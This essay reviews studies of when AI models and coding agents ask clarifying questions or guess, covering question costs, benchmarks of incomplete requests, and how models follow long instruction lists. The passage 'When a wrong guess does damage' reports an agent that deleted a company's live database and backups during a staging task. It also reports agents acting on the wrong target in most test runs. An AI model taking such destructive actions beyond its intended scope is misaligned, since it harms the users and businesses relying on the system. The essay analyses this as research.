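When a speaker leaves out a detail, the listener can fill it in from context or ask. Filling it in works well if the speaker omits only what the context supplies, but some speakers are less careful. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models learn how careful a speaker is, and whether they then ask careless speakers more questions than careful ones.

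The Build What I Mean test is a building game on a 9 × 9 grid. The speaker describes a structure of coloured blocks, and the model replies with the colour and position of every block. Some instructions omit a colour or a number. One asks for a stack of three green blocks and continues, "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one", without giving its height. The natural guess is that the new stack should be as tall as the last one, so the builder uses three yellow blocks. If the colour is missing, the natural guess is the colour of the last structure. People in an earlier study made these guesses without any training, and so did the models.

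Each model works with two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which 8 are complete, 6 lack a colour and 6 lack a number. Filling in the missing detail to match the last structure is right for all 12 of Pia's incomplete instructions but only 4 of Lisa's. The details Lisa does give are always reliable. After each round, the model learns what the speaker wanted, so it can discover how the speakers differ.

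### When a question is worth its price

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The builder may ask one question per round, which costs 5 points. If p is the probability that its guess is right, the average scores are

- guess: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- ask: 10 − 5 = 5, if the answer settles the matter

Guessing and asking earn the same on average at p = 0.75, so the builder should ask when p is lower. With Pia, guessing earns 10 points and asking earns 5. With Lisa, p is 4/12, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average while asking still earns 5. Choosing a different colour from the last one wouldn't help. If the other five colours are equally likely, a guess at any one of them would be right only 13 per cent of the time.

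The best policy is therefore never to ask Pia and always to ask Lisa. A builder can't know this at the start, but it can learn it from little evidence. Suppose it knows that a speaker is like either Pia or Lisa, with equal probability. At the first omission, p is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67, so it should ask. If the answer doesn't match the last structure, the speaker must be like Lisa, and the builder should keep asking. If it does match, the probability that she is like Pia rises to 0.75 and p rises to 0.83. The builder should then guess until a guess fails.

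### What the models did

Bila and colleagues tested three models from 2025, each in four games of 40 rounds. The scores below are calculated from the models' accuracy and number of questions. The last three rows show what simple policies would score if the builder made no other mistakes.

| Builder | Questions to Pia (per 20 rounds) | Questions to Lisa (per 20 rounds) | Correct structures | Score over 160 rounds |
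|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 735 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 665 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 900 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 80% | 960 |
| Always ask about omissions | 12 | 12 | 100% | 1,120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 1,360 |

GPT-5.1 asked Pia one question in 160 rounds and asked no others. Gemini asked about nearly every omission, whoever was speaking. Claude asked Lisa one more question per block than Pia, too small a difference to mean much over four games. All three scored lower than a builder that never asked questions and always matched the last structure. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but scored lower because it lost 475 points for asking 95 questions.

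Gemini's mistakes are puzzling, since it asked about 95 of the 96 omissions. In a separate experiment, the models got more than 95 per cent of the complete instructions right. If Gemini did as well in this experiment, at least 20 of its 23 mistakes came in rounds with an omission, almost all of them after it had asked. Asking would then have led to the right structure at most 79 per cent of the time, so a question would be worth about 1 point instead of 5.

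Bila and colleagues describe the answers, which GPT-4o-mini generated, as consistently correct. On the same benchmark, Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026) found in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* that when their program asked "How many blocks should be in the stack?", the answer was wrong 23 per cent of the time. The answering model saw only the coordinates of the finished structure, not the instruction, so it couldn't tell which stack the question was about. Whitten and colleagues changed the program to name the stack's colour.

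If an answer is right with probability a, asking earns 20a − 15 points on average, and the threshold for asking drops from 0.75 to a − 0.25. For the vague question, a is 0.77, so the threshold is 0.52. The program's simple rules for guessing a missing number were right about 65 per cent of the time, so guessing would have earned 3 points on average and asking the vague question only 0.4.

Whitten and colleagues' program got 94.6 per cent of structures right using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model than the three above. It asked better questions and used ordinary code to work out the height of each block. Without the questions, accuracy fell to 76.7 per cent. The full program scored 947 points, which implies that it asked 96 questions, one for every omission. It therefore also treated Pia and Lisa alike, and lost 240 points by asking Pia for details it could have guessed.

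Other studies have tested how well newer models decide when to ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) measures how far a model falls short of the best possible balance between questions and results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, followed by the much older GPT-4.1. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found that recent models were still poor at noticing when a search request needed clarifying. Telling them to look out for ambiguity raised their average detection score from 45.3 to 64.9 per cent. These tests are only indirect evidence about how a newer model would treat Lisa, but they suggest that models don't necessarily get better at deciding when to ask with each generation.

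### Confidence ratings and human questions

In the separate experiment, the models couldn't ask questions and instead rated from 1 to 4 how certain they were of each structure. When an instruction omitted something, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. Ratings for complete instructions were the same for both speakers, so GPT-5.1 and Gemini seem to have learned to distrust Lisa's omissions while still trusting her words. GPT-5.1's ratings distinguished the speakers most clearly, yet it asked almost no questions when it could.

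Bila and colleagues conclude that the models can detect an unreliable speaker but fail to act on it. The ratings don't quite prove this, because a rating isn't a probability. GPT-5.1's average rating for Lisa's omissions was about 2.75 out of 4, which doesn't show whether it put its chance of guessing right above or below 75 per cent. The ratings also came from different games. But in the game with questions, GPT-5.1 was shown a lower score after each wrong guess, so it had good reason to try asking.

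When the researchers asked the models to compare the speakers, the models wrote that Lisa left out more information, though both speakers left out the same amount. The number of omissions therefore doesn't explain why Pia's were safe to fill in.

People in the earlier study could type questions, although nobody answered them. Forty people, half of the sample, asked at least one. Together they asked 297 questions during Lisa's instructions and 220 during Pia's, or 7.4 and 5.5 per person. They distinguished between the speakers only slightly, and they asked Pia many unnecessary questions. They lost no points by asking, so their behaviour isn't a direct standard for the models. *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) reports that people adapted quickly to the two speakers on average, but some didn't adapt at all.

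People's confidence can also change without changing what they do. In Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues' *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, 96 people played a game like the one with the green circle. One partner chose informative words and the other chose any true word at random. Listeners became more confident with the first partner and less confident with the second, but with both they mostly chose the object an informative speaker would have meant. This made sense, because that object was right two-thirds of the time even with the random speaker. If they could have asked the random speaker under Build What I Mean's scoring, they should have, since two-thirds is below the 0.75 threshold for asking.

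### Expecting too much care

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a similar mistake in robots that learn what people want by watching them. Suppose a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. If both grass and pavement are allowed, a person simply going somewhere walks on the grass half the time, while a person trying to teach the robot always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

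The robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is banned, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes that she is just walking, it raises the probability of a ban to 2/3. If it assumes that she is teaching it, it becomes certain of the ban. That certainty is a mistake if she never meant to teach it anything, just as it is a mistake to read "the same colour as before" into Lisa's silence.

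Milli and Dragan prove a general result about such mistakes. Call a robot trusting if it assumes that the person is choosing her actions to be informative, and cautious if it doesn't. The two share the same payoff, and the proof has three steps:

1. With an informative person, the trusting robot does at least as well as the cautious one, because its behaviour is the best response to her.
2. With a cautious robot, an informative person does at least as well as an uninformative one, because she has adapted her behaviour to help it.
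3. With an uninformative person, the cautious robot does at least as well as the trusting one, because its behaviour is the best response to her.

A trusting robot with an uninformative person therefore never does better than a cautious robot with an informative one. Build What I Mean fits this pattern if the trusting builder always guesses and the cautious one always asks. For the 12 omissions, the trusting builder scores 120 with Pia and −40 with Lisa, while the cautious builder scores 60 with either.

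The proof alone doesn't justify Milli and Dragan's inference that cautious robots are preferable. It compares robots working with different people, but a designer can choose only the robot. She needs to know how many points each mistake loses compared with the right choice for the same person. Here, trusting Lisa loses 100 points and questioning Pia loses 60, so caution is safer. If the penalty for a question were 8 points instead of 5, the scores would still be in the order the proof requires, but trusting Lisa would lose 64 points and questioning Pia 96.

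Their human data are better evidence. Sixty people moved through grids with coloured tiles, some of which took away points, and one group knew that another person would learn from watching them. Even when people were trying to teach, the cautious robot worked out which colours were dangerous at least as well as the trusting one. About 30 per cent of these people behaved more like someone who wasn't teaching. In simulations, that proportion reduced the trusting robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, which was still better than the cautious robot's, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways. Giving the trusting robot a model that predicted people better didn't help, since a model can be right about most of what people do but wrong about the few actions that reveal what they want.

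### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

One way to improve a model's questions is to reward it for how much it learns from them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of an AI agent serving simulated customers. Leaving aside an adjustment for the length of the goal's description, the reward is

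log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)

With base 2 logarithms, this reward is the number of bits the exchange supplied. A question that raises the true goal's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 earns 1. Not asking earns 0, and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. The simulated customers gave details only in response to specific questions, so that the model could not earn rewards by asking vague ones.

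In Build What I Mean, this reward would favour the right questions, provided the builder already knew the speakers. Asking Pia for a missing colour supplies no information, while asking Lisa supplies about 2.5 bits on average if the five colours she didn't use last are equally likely.

Training reduced the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the agent's success rate from 14.9 to 17.8 per cent. Across five different agents, success averaged 23.6 per cent with no questions and 27.3 per cent with the trained model's questions. The gains are small partly because missing information wasn't the main problem. When Deng and colleagues gave the first agent the customer's full request, it still succeeded only 18 per cent of the time. The method also requires knowing the customer's true goal during training, which is easy with simulated customers but hard with real ones.

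Other systems use information gain in different ways. *CLAIM* (2026) generates several possible questions and picks the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) compared several ways of training a model to ask questions in software work. Only one resulted in a model that produced more working programs than the untrained model while asking fewer questions.

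Choosing a good question is different from deciding whether to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) used separate rewards for the two. When the researchers removed the reward for deciding when to ask, the model missed many more ambiguous requests. Removing the reward for information gain made its questions less useful, though it still mostly asked at the right times.

### The price of a question

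Bila and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed price of 5 points doesn't match the costs of real conversation, which vary and which nobody announces. If c is the price of a question and d is the difference in value between a right and a wrong result, a listener who can count on the answer should ask when

p < 1 − c/d

In Build What I Mean, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If mistakes were more serious and d were 100, it would be 0.95. If they were easy to undo and d were 6, it would be 0.17, and the builder should guess even with Lisa. Asking almost nothing, as GPT-5.1 did, could therefore be a good policy when mistakes are easy to undo, and asking constantly, as Gemini did, could be reasonable when they are serious, but neither policy suits the values the researchers set.

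The criticism affects the models' ranking more than the finding that they failed to distinguish the speakers. Asking only Lisa remains the best policy as long as each question deducts no more than 13.3 points, so that finding doesn't depend on the choice of 5. The ranking does depend on it, since with a deduction of 4 points the same behaviour would have given Gemini 760 points and GPT-5.1 736. The limit of one question per round may affect the ranking too. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a GPT model did best when models could ask one or two questions, but ERNIE, a Chinese model, did best when they could ask three.

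Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, varied both the penalty for asking a question and the stakes of the decision. Their program estimates how much better its decision would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty. The researchers tested it on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping, and made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. The program matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons, and the exceptions came when the penalty was high. At the highest penalty, it asked too many questions and scored −0.96, while a program that never asked scored 0.

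Dong and colleagues still apply the same penalty to every question, which they call a simplification. A user may not mind the first question but find the fifth annoying. Too many questions can also make the agent perform worse. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, the success rate rose from about 15 per cent to over 21 per cent, then levelled off or fell, even though it included no penalty for asking. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

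## Incomplete requests to coding agents

The instructions in Build What I Mean left out only a colour or a number, so the builder had few structures to choose from. A request to change a large program can leave out much more, and there are too many possible changes to list. Researchers can still mark the result because programmers write tests that run the changed program and check what it does.

Much of this research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 Python projects. An issue is a report of a bug or missing feature posted on the code-sharing website GitHub. Each comes with the project's code from that time and the tests for the fix. A coding agent, which is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, gets the issue and the code but doesn't see the tests. If its changes pass the tests, it has done the intended task.

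This lets researchers delete details from an issue, keep the code and tests the same, and count how many more attempts fail. Human annotators had already removed issues that were too vague for an expert to solve, so the originals should contain everything necessary. But the tests don't check everything a speaker wants. If she cares about the wording of an error message and no test checks it, an agent can choose any wording and still pass, so the results won't show that the omission mattered.

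### Bug reports without the details

For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn every issue into a short summary. They asked it to describe the general problem too abstractly for an agent to solve it. The summaries kept about 18 per cent of the original words on average. The researchers then tested six models in three settings:

- Full: the agent gets the original issue and the developers' comments on it.
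- Hidden: the agent gets only the summary and can't ask anything.
- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and must ask a simulated user for more. GPT-4o plays the user, who has the original issue, the comments and a list of the files that need changing.

One summary described a method that failed when given bytes, although a similar method could handle both text and bytes. Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method it was, and the simulated user's answer, "Header.fromstring", narrowed the problem from the whole project to one method.

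All six models solved more issues when they could ask questions, but still fewer than when they had the complete issues. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate on complete issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80 per cent, DeepSeek-v2 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 54 per cent.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that interaction produced a relative gain in performance of up to 74 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), attributes this gain to Haiku, which solved 26.8 per cent of issues when it could ask questions. It must therefore have solved about 15 per cent from the summaries alone and about a third from the complete issues. Asking questions raised its success rate by about 11 percentage points over the summaries alone.

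How much an agent needed to be told depended on what it could find out by itself. In principle, an agent can work out the list of files from the code. But DeepSeek-v2 solved 13.2 per cent of issues when it asked for the list and got it, and 4.6 per cent otherwise. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67.2 and 60.8 per cent. The agents chose when to ask, so these aren't controlled comparisons, but they fit the idea that a better programmer needs less explanation.

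Some models may also have memorized the fixes. The issues are public, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues mention leaked data as one possible reason for success in the Hidden setting. A model that saw a fix during training assigns the intended change a high probability from the start, and it would probably need a more detailed request for the same kind of bug in a private project.

### Noticing that something is missing

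In the Interaction setting, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back details. To find out whether agents notice this themselves, the researchers gave them either the complete issue or the summary at random and told them that they could ask questions. Three versions of the prompt encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows how often each model made the right choice, which was to ask about summaries and not about complete issues:

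| Model | Neutral | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen never asked questions, which gives any agent a score of 50 per cent. With strong encouragement to ask, Llama asked questions for 94 per cent of the summaries and 93 per cent of the complete issues, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked for 82 per cent of the summaries and 3 per cent of the complete issues. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

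These results are poor, given that the incomplete issues had lost most of their words. But the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later would count as not noticing that information was missing, even though reading first is often the better strategy. In the Interaction setting, the Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code before asking. Sonnet 4 asked 4 questions on average and learned about as much as Qwen, which asked 6 when the researchers forced it to ask.

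In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to edit the code and another to follow the work and look for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified issues that had details removed, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent. The success rate on complete issues was 70.8 per cent, according to the paper's discussion page.

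According to ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, the single agent also had instructions to check for gaps at every turn. Telling an agent to check was therefore less effective than giving the job to a second agent, though two agents presumably use more computing power. In the same summary, the figure is 70.4 per cent for an agent that was told the issue was incomplete and made to ask before starting. It seems that Sonnet 4.5 could get and use the information it needed, and that its main difficulty was recognising when to ask.

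*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog article about this research, reports that the model solved 54.8 per cent of the stripped issues when it couldn't ask. Its other figures make it possible to work out where the pair's questions helped:

| Issues | Solved without questions | Solved by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 344 that the pair asked about | 153 | 227 |
| 156 that it didn't ask about | 121 | 120 |

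So the pair mostly asked no questions when the code already supplied enough information. However, all 500 issues were incomplete, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pair would ask unnecessary questions about complete ones. Another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4 per cent as a pair, but it asked about 87 per cent of the issues and averaged 8.7 questions on each of those, compared with 3.1 for Claude.

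Missing information can do much more damage when the agent has no project to read. *ClarEval* (2026) takes short, self-contained programming problems and removes a goal or premise, or makes a term ambiguous. The blog article reports a success rate of 89.0 per cent with clear instructions and 8.9 per cent with incomplete ones. The deletions may have been harsher than those in the stripped issues, but the agent also has nowhere else to find the missing information when a problem is self-contained.

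Newer models still benefit from a separate procedure for choosing questions. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that both simple prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often miss necessary questions. Its own method collects many possible questions, then tries to keep only those whose answers would change what the program does. In tests with agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older GPT-5-mini, this method had the highest F1 score with all four models.

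F1 combines two shares: the share of the necessary questions that an agent asked, and the share of its questions that were necessary. *HiL-Bench*, another test of when agents ask for help, gives the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and fills four of five gaps. The first share is 80 per cent and the second is 8 per cent, so the agent's F1 is only 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / (0.8 + 0.08), or 14.5 per cent.

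### Which details had to be stated

A summary removes many details at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two at a time. A language model first divides a complete instruction into pieces of information. These may concern the goal, a constraint such as a time limit, an input such as a particular file, or the context, such as who "the team" is. It then scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. The pieces to remove first are those with the highest

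priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

These scores are only predictions. To find out whether a detail really had to be stated, the researchers ran agents several times on each shortened instruction and compared the results. They sorted the omissions into three groups:

- Outcome-critical: every run fails.
- Divergent: at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states.
- Benign: every run ends in the same successful state.

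Deletions that created a different but complete task were also discarded. For example, if deleting the age range turns a request for all users aged 18 to 34 into a request for all users, the agent has no reason to think anything is missing.

The final collection has 285 shortened instructions, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. One hundred come from SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark, and the others come from tests of office work and tool use. The proportions don't show how often omissions matter in practice, because the researchers chose roughly how many of each type to include.

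The groups correspond loosely to the number of bits the missing detail would have supplied. When the omission is benign, the agent already gives the intended task a probability near 1, so the detail would have added almost no information. When the agent fills the gap correctly half the time, the detail would have added about 1 bit. When the omission is outcome-critical, the agent gives the intended task such a low probability that it never chooses it.

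This works only if wrong guesses cause the failures, and a few runs can't establish that. An agent that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would fail three runs in a row about a third of the time, so three runs could make a divergent omission look outcome-critical.

"Benign" covers both indifferent omissions, where any choice will do, and inferred ones, which the agents filled in correctly. Someone writing a request can ignore the difference only if her agent infers as well as the ones in the trials, because then she can safely leave out either kind of detail.

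On the coding tasks, Pu and colleagues counted a success if at least one of three runs passed:

| Model | Complete instruction | Shortened | Shortened, could ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The first column covers 75 original tasks and the others cover 100 shortened versions of them, so some tasks count more than once in those columns. This may be why GPT-5.2 seems to do better with a shortened instruction than with a complete one.

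Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in only 11 per cent of the coding runs, compared with 73 per cent of the tool-use runs and 79 per cent of the office runs. It may have learned to work alone on code, or it may have relied on the project for the missing details. Relying on the project would sometimes have been a mistake, since the model solved fewer tasks than it did with complete instructions.

Results on the tool-use tasks suggest which kinds of detail a speaker most needs to include. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the tasks when the instructions were complete, 47 per cent when a detail was missing, and 78 per cent when a detail was missing but it could ask questions. Without asking, it solved 37 per cent of the tasks that lacked a constraint and 92 per cent of those that lacked context, though there seem to have been only a dozen of the latter. Agents can often work out from the surrounding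 material which team is meant, but they are much less likely to guess a budget that only the user knows.

Replacing a detail with a vague phrase can be worse than deleting it. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with words such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail entirely could lead them to detect that something was missing. "The file" suggests that the speaker could mean only one file.

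Agents adjusted how often they asked questions when the prompt described how much a question would inconvenience the user. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt said the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when it said the user was a busy executive. Its average score on the steps of each task rose by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

### What people really leave out

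*Ambig-SWE* and *LHAW* both look for the most damaging deletions. *Ambig-SWE* asks for a summary that an agent can't use, and *LHAW* gives priority to removing details that are necessary and hard to guess. People usually try to omit what they expect the listener to know, so a real user's average omission is probably less harmful than one in these tests.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that annotators had judged too vague. The real issues contained more error messages, code, links and half-finished thoughts, though some had as little detail as the summaries. One consisted of little more than a request for a way to print a certain function as plain text in a mathematics program. The researchers couldn't use the vague issues in their main experiment because nobody had written complete versions to compare them with.

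In another way, artificial gaps are too easy to fill. Someone wrote down every deleted detail before the experiment, so the simulated user can supply it as soon as the agent asks. A real user may never have thought about it. *AM-Bench* (2026) even assumes that the answer restores everything missing. If an agent asks for clarification, the benchmark replaces the result of that run with the average from three runs with the complete instruction. In Build What I Mean, by contrast, vague questions sometimes got wrong answers.

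Some newer tests are designed to be closer to real use. People checked that the gaps in *HiL-Bench* were realistic, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds its simulated users from recordings of real coding sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects such sessions. In one, a user asked an agent to update a README file, which explains what a project is and how to use it. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, apparently believing the instruction had been clear enough.

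Recent models still fail some tasks because they don't work out unstated requirements. *SWE-RPG* (2026), a blog article, describes a benchmark of the same name in which agents solved 31.5 per cent of tasks on average. The best result, 49.7 per cent, came from Kimi K3 running in the agent program OpenCode. About 35 per cent of failures came from not working out the requirements, compared with 22 per cent from errors in writing the code and 11 per cent from errors in planning.

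The same model and program solved 97.7 per cent of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). The original *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) gave agents a list of requirements and an interface description with each problem to remove ambiguity, and the best model in its first tests solved 43.6 per cent. The scores of 49.7 and 97.7 per cent come from different sets of tasks, so missing requirements don't explain the whole gap between them. Still, the best agents now solve nearly all of a set of hard coding tasks when someone has written down the requirements, and they seem much less reliable when they have to work the requirements out.

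### When a wrong guess does damage

Outside a benchmark, a wrong guess can do more harm than failing a test. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 accident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. The user meant it to stay there, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them. This account is second-hand, and a clearer instruction might not have been enough. Denying the agent access to the live system would have been more dependable protection.

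In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details while controlling the side effects of their actions. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It says the assistant should consider which actions depend most on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

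The rule leaves the model to judge how sure it must be before acting. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tries a more specific instruction. Its prompt has the agent first consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option (an indifferent omission) or probably has a preference she didn't mention (an inferred one). The agent then rates its uncertainty from 0 to 1, and if the rating reaches a set threshold, it must ask the user.

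To test how careful agents are, Ji and colleagues built 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project or undoing a release. They wrote the instruction for each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how much harm a mistake could do. A vague version might say "the old one" when several objects fit, instead of naming one object. The system and the correct action were the same in all 32 versions.

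The tests covered five combinations of agent and model, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. These rates are high partly because most of the instructions were deliberately vague, and an agent choosing among several old branches will usually pick the wrong one. But the agents could have asked a question or done nothing instead.

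Coding agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a live or shared system. Under the rule from Build What I Mean, an agent should be more certain before guessing when a mistake would do more harm, so the error rate alone understates this failing.

The researchers had turned off the prompts that ask a person to approve each action. Those prompts could prevent some accidents, but only if people read them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of the prompts. Most of those actions may well have been harmless, but someone used to approving them could easily approve a harmful one, especially if the prompt shows the command but not which system it will affect.

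## Stating every requirement: long prompts and instruction files

Coding agents often fail to notice that a request leaves something out, so one precaution is to state every requirement. Developers who build applications on language models have a particular reason to do this, because they write one prompt that has to work for every user and aren't there to answer the model's questions. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark based on real agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each.

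Extra detail can rule out tasks the speaker doesn't want. But it gives the model more to keep track of, so the model may neglect other instructions. It can also make something incidental look important, as redundant adjectives sometimes do in human conversation.

### Requirements nobody stated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied how models handle requirements that a prompt omits when they give travel advice, write product descriptions and explain code. The researchers collected requirements that developers might want from published prompts, from GPT-4o's suggestions of how each task could go wrong, and from faults GPT-4o found in smaller models' answers. Three people then marked the requirements they thought important, and the researchers kept 20 per task that at least one person had marked. For travel advice, these included using a friendly tone, not handling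 bookings, and warning when the weather might spoil an activity.

Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. This let the researchers compare how often a model met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. Either a program or another language model checked the answers, and the language model's verdicts agreed with a person's 95.6 per cent of the time.

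Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often on average when it was unstated, and 93.1 points less often in the worst case. Every prompt stated ten requirements, so this difference mostly reflects the benefit of ruling out unwanted answers. But in 41.1 per cent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. Stating the requirement in those cases would have added at most 0.03 bits of information (log₂(1/0.98)).

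Models guessed 70.7 per cent of formatting requirements this reliably, but only 22.9 per cent of those that apply only in some situations, such as the weather warning. They also guessed 65.2 per cent of the requirements from developers' own prompts, so the models would have done much of what developers wrote down anyway. The models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini) are old now, and newer ones may guess more. The rate also depends on the task. It was only 25.1 per cent when the researchers added health advice and lesson planning.

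### Guesses that stop working

Whether a model correctly guesses an unstated requirement can depend on other requirements that seem unrelated to it. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements were in the prompt, success on an unstated requirement varied with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice that for stated ones. Some of the variation came from requirements that conflicted with each other. Without those, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements but still 7.9 for unstated ones (7.1 in the paper's appendix).

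Updating the model caused similar trouble. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance with 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 per cent, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. If a developer had left that requirement out because the model already met it, nothing in her prompt would have preserved the behaviour.

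She might not notice the change for some time. Suppose a requirement applies to a fifth of users' questions and the model breaks it in half of those cases. Then one answer in ten has the fault, and the chance of not seeing it in N answers is 0.9ᴺ. She would have to read 29 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and repeat this after every update.

### Writing everything in

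Models meet stated requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, so stating every requirement is only a partial remedy for the fragility of unstated ones. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama. The drop was much larger for some requirements than for others, and GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

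An average of 85 per cent is low for someone who needs all 19 requirements met. If the failures were independent, fewer than 5 per cent of answers would meet them all (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046). At 98.7 per cent each, about 78 per cent would.

Competition for the model's attention explains only part of the fall. In 11.4 per cent of pairs, stating one requirement lowered success on the other by more than 5 points. For example, asking for details of a program's error handling or the libraries it uses made the explanation less suitable for beginners. Perfect attention would not remove this conflict, so the developer has to decide which requirement she wants more. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also attributes part of the decline to such conflicts, which become more common as instructions are added.

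*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) isolates the effect of the number of rules by using rules that cannot conflict. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made 95 per cent of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules.

### Whether newer models still lose track

How much models have improved since then depends greatly on the kind of instruction. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68 per cent. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that newer models included all 500 when the test was repeated in May 2026. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words when given 5,000.

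Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, concludes that developers can now write much longer instruction files. But an instruction to include a word is easy to follow, because once the word is in the report, later text can't break the rule. A limit on the number of paragraphs or sentences is harder to follow because it applies until the last line.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested models on mixes of harder constraints, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs and keeping every word within a certain length. GPT-5.5, which could include thousands of keywords, met all the constraints in fewer than half its answers once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three or fewer. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so a model that meets each of seven constraints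 91 per cent of the time meets all seven only about half the time.

Asking the models to plan first did not change this limit. Letting them correct their answers, or taking the best of five attempts, raised it by only one or two constraints.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested longer lists of rules for a short essay. The essay met every rule this often:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
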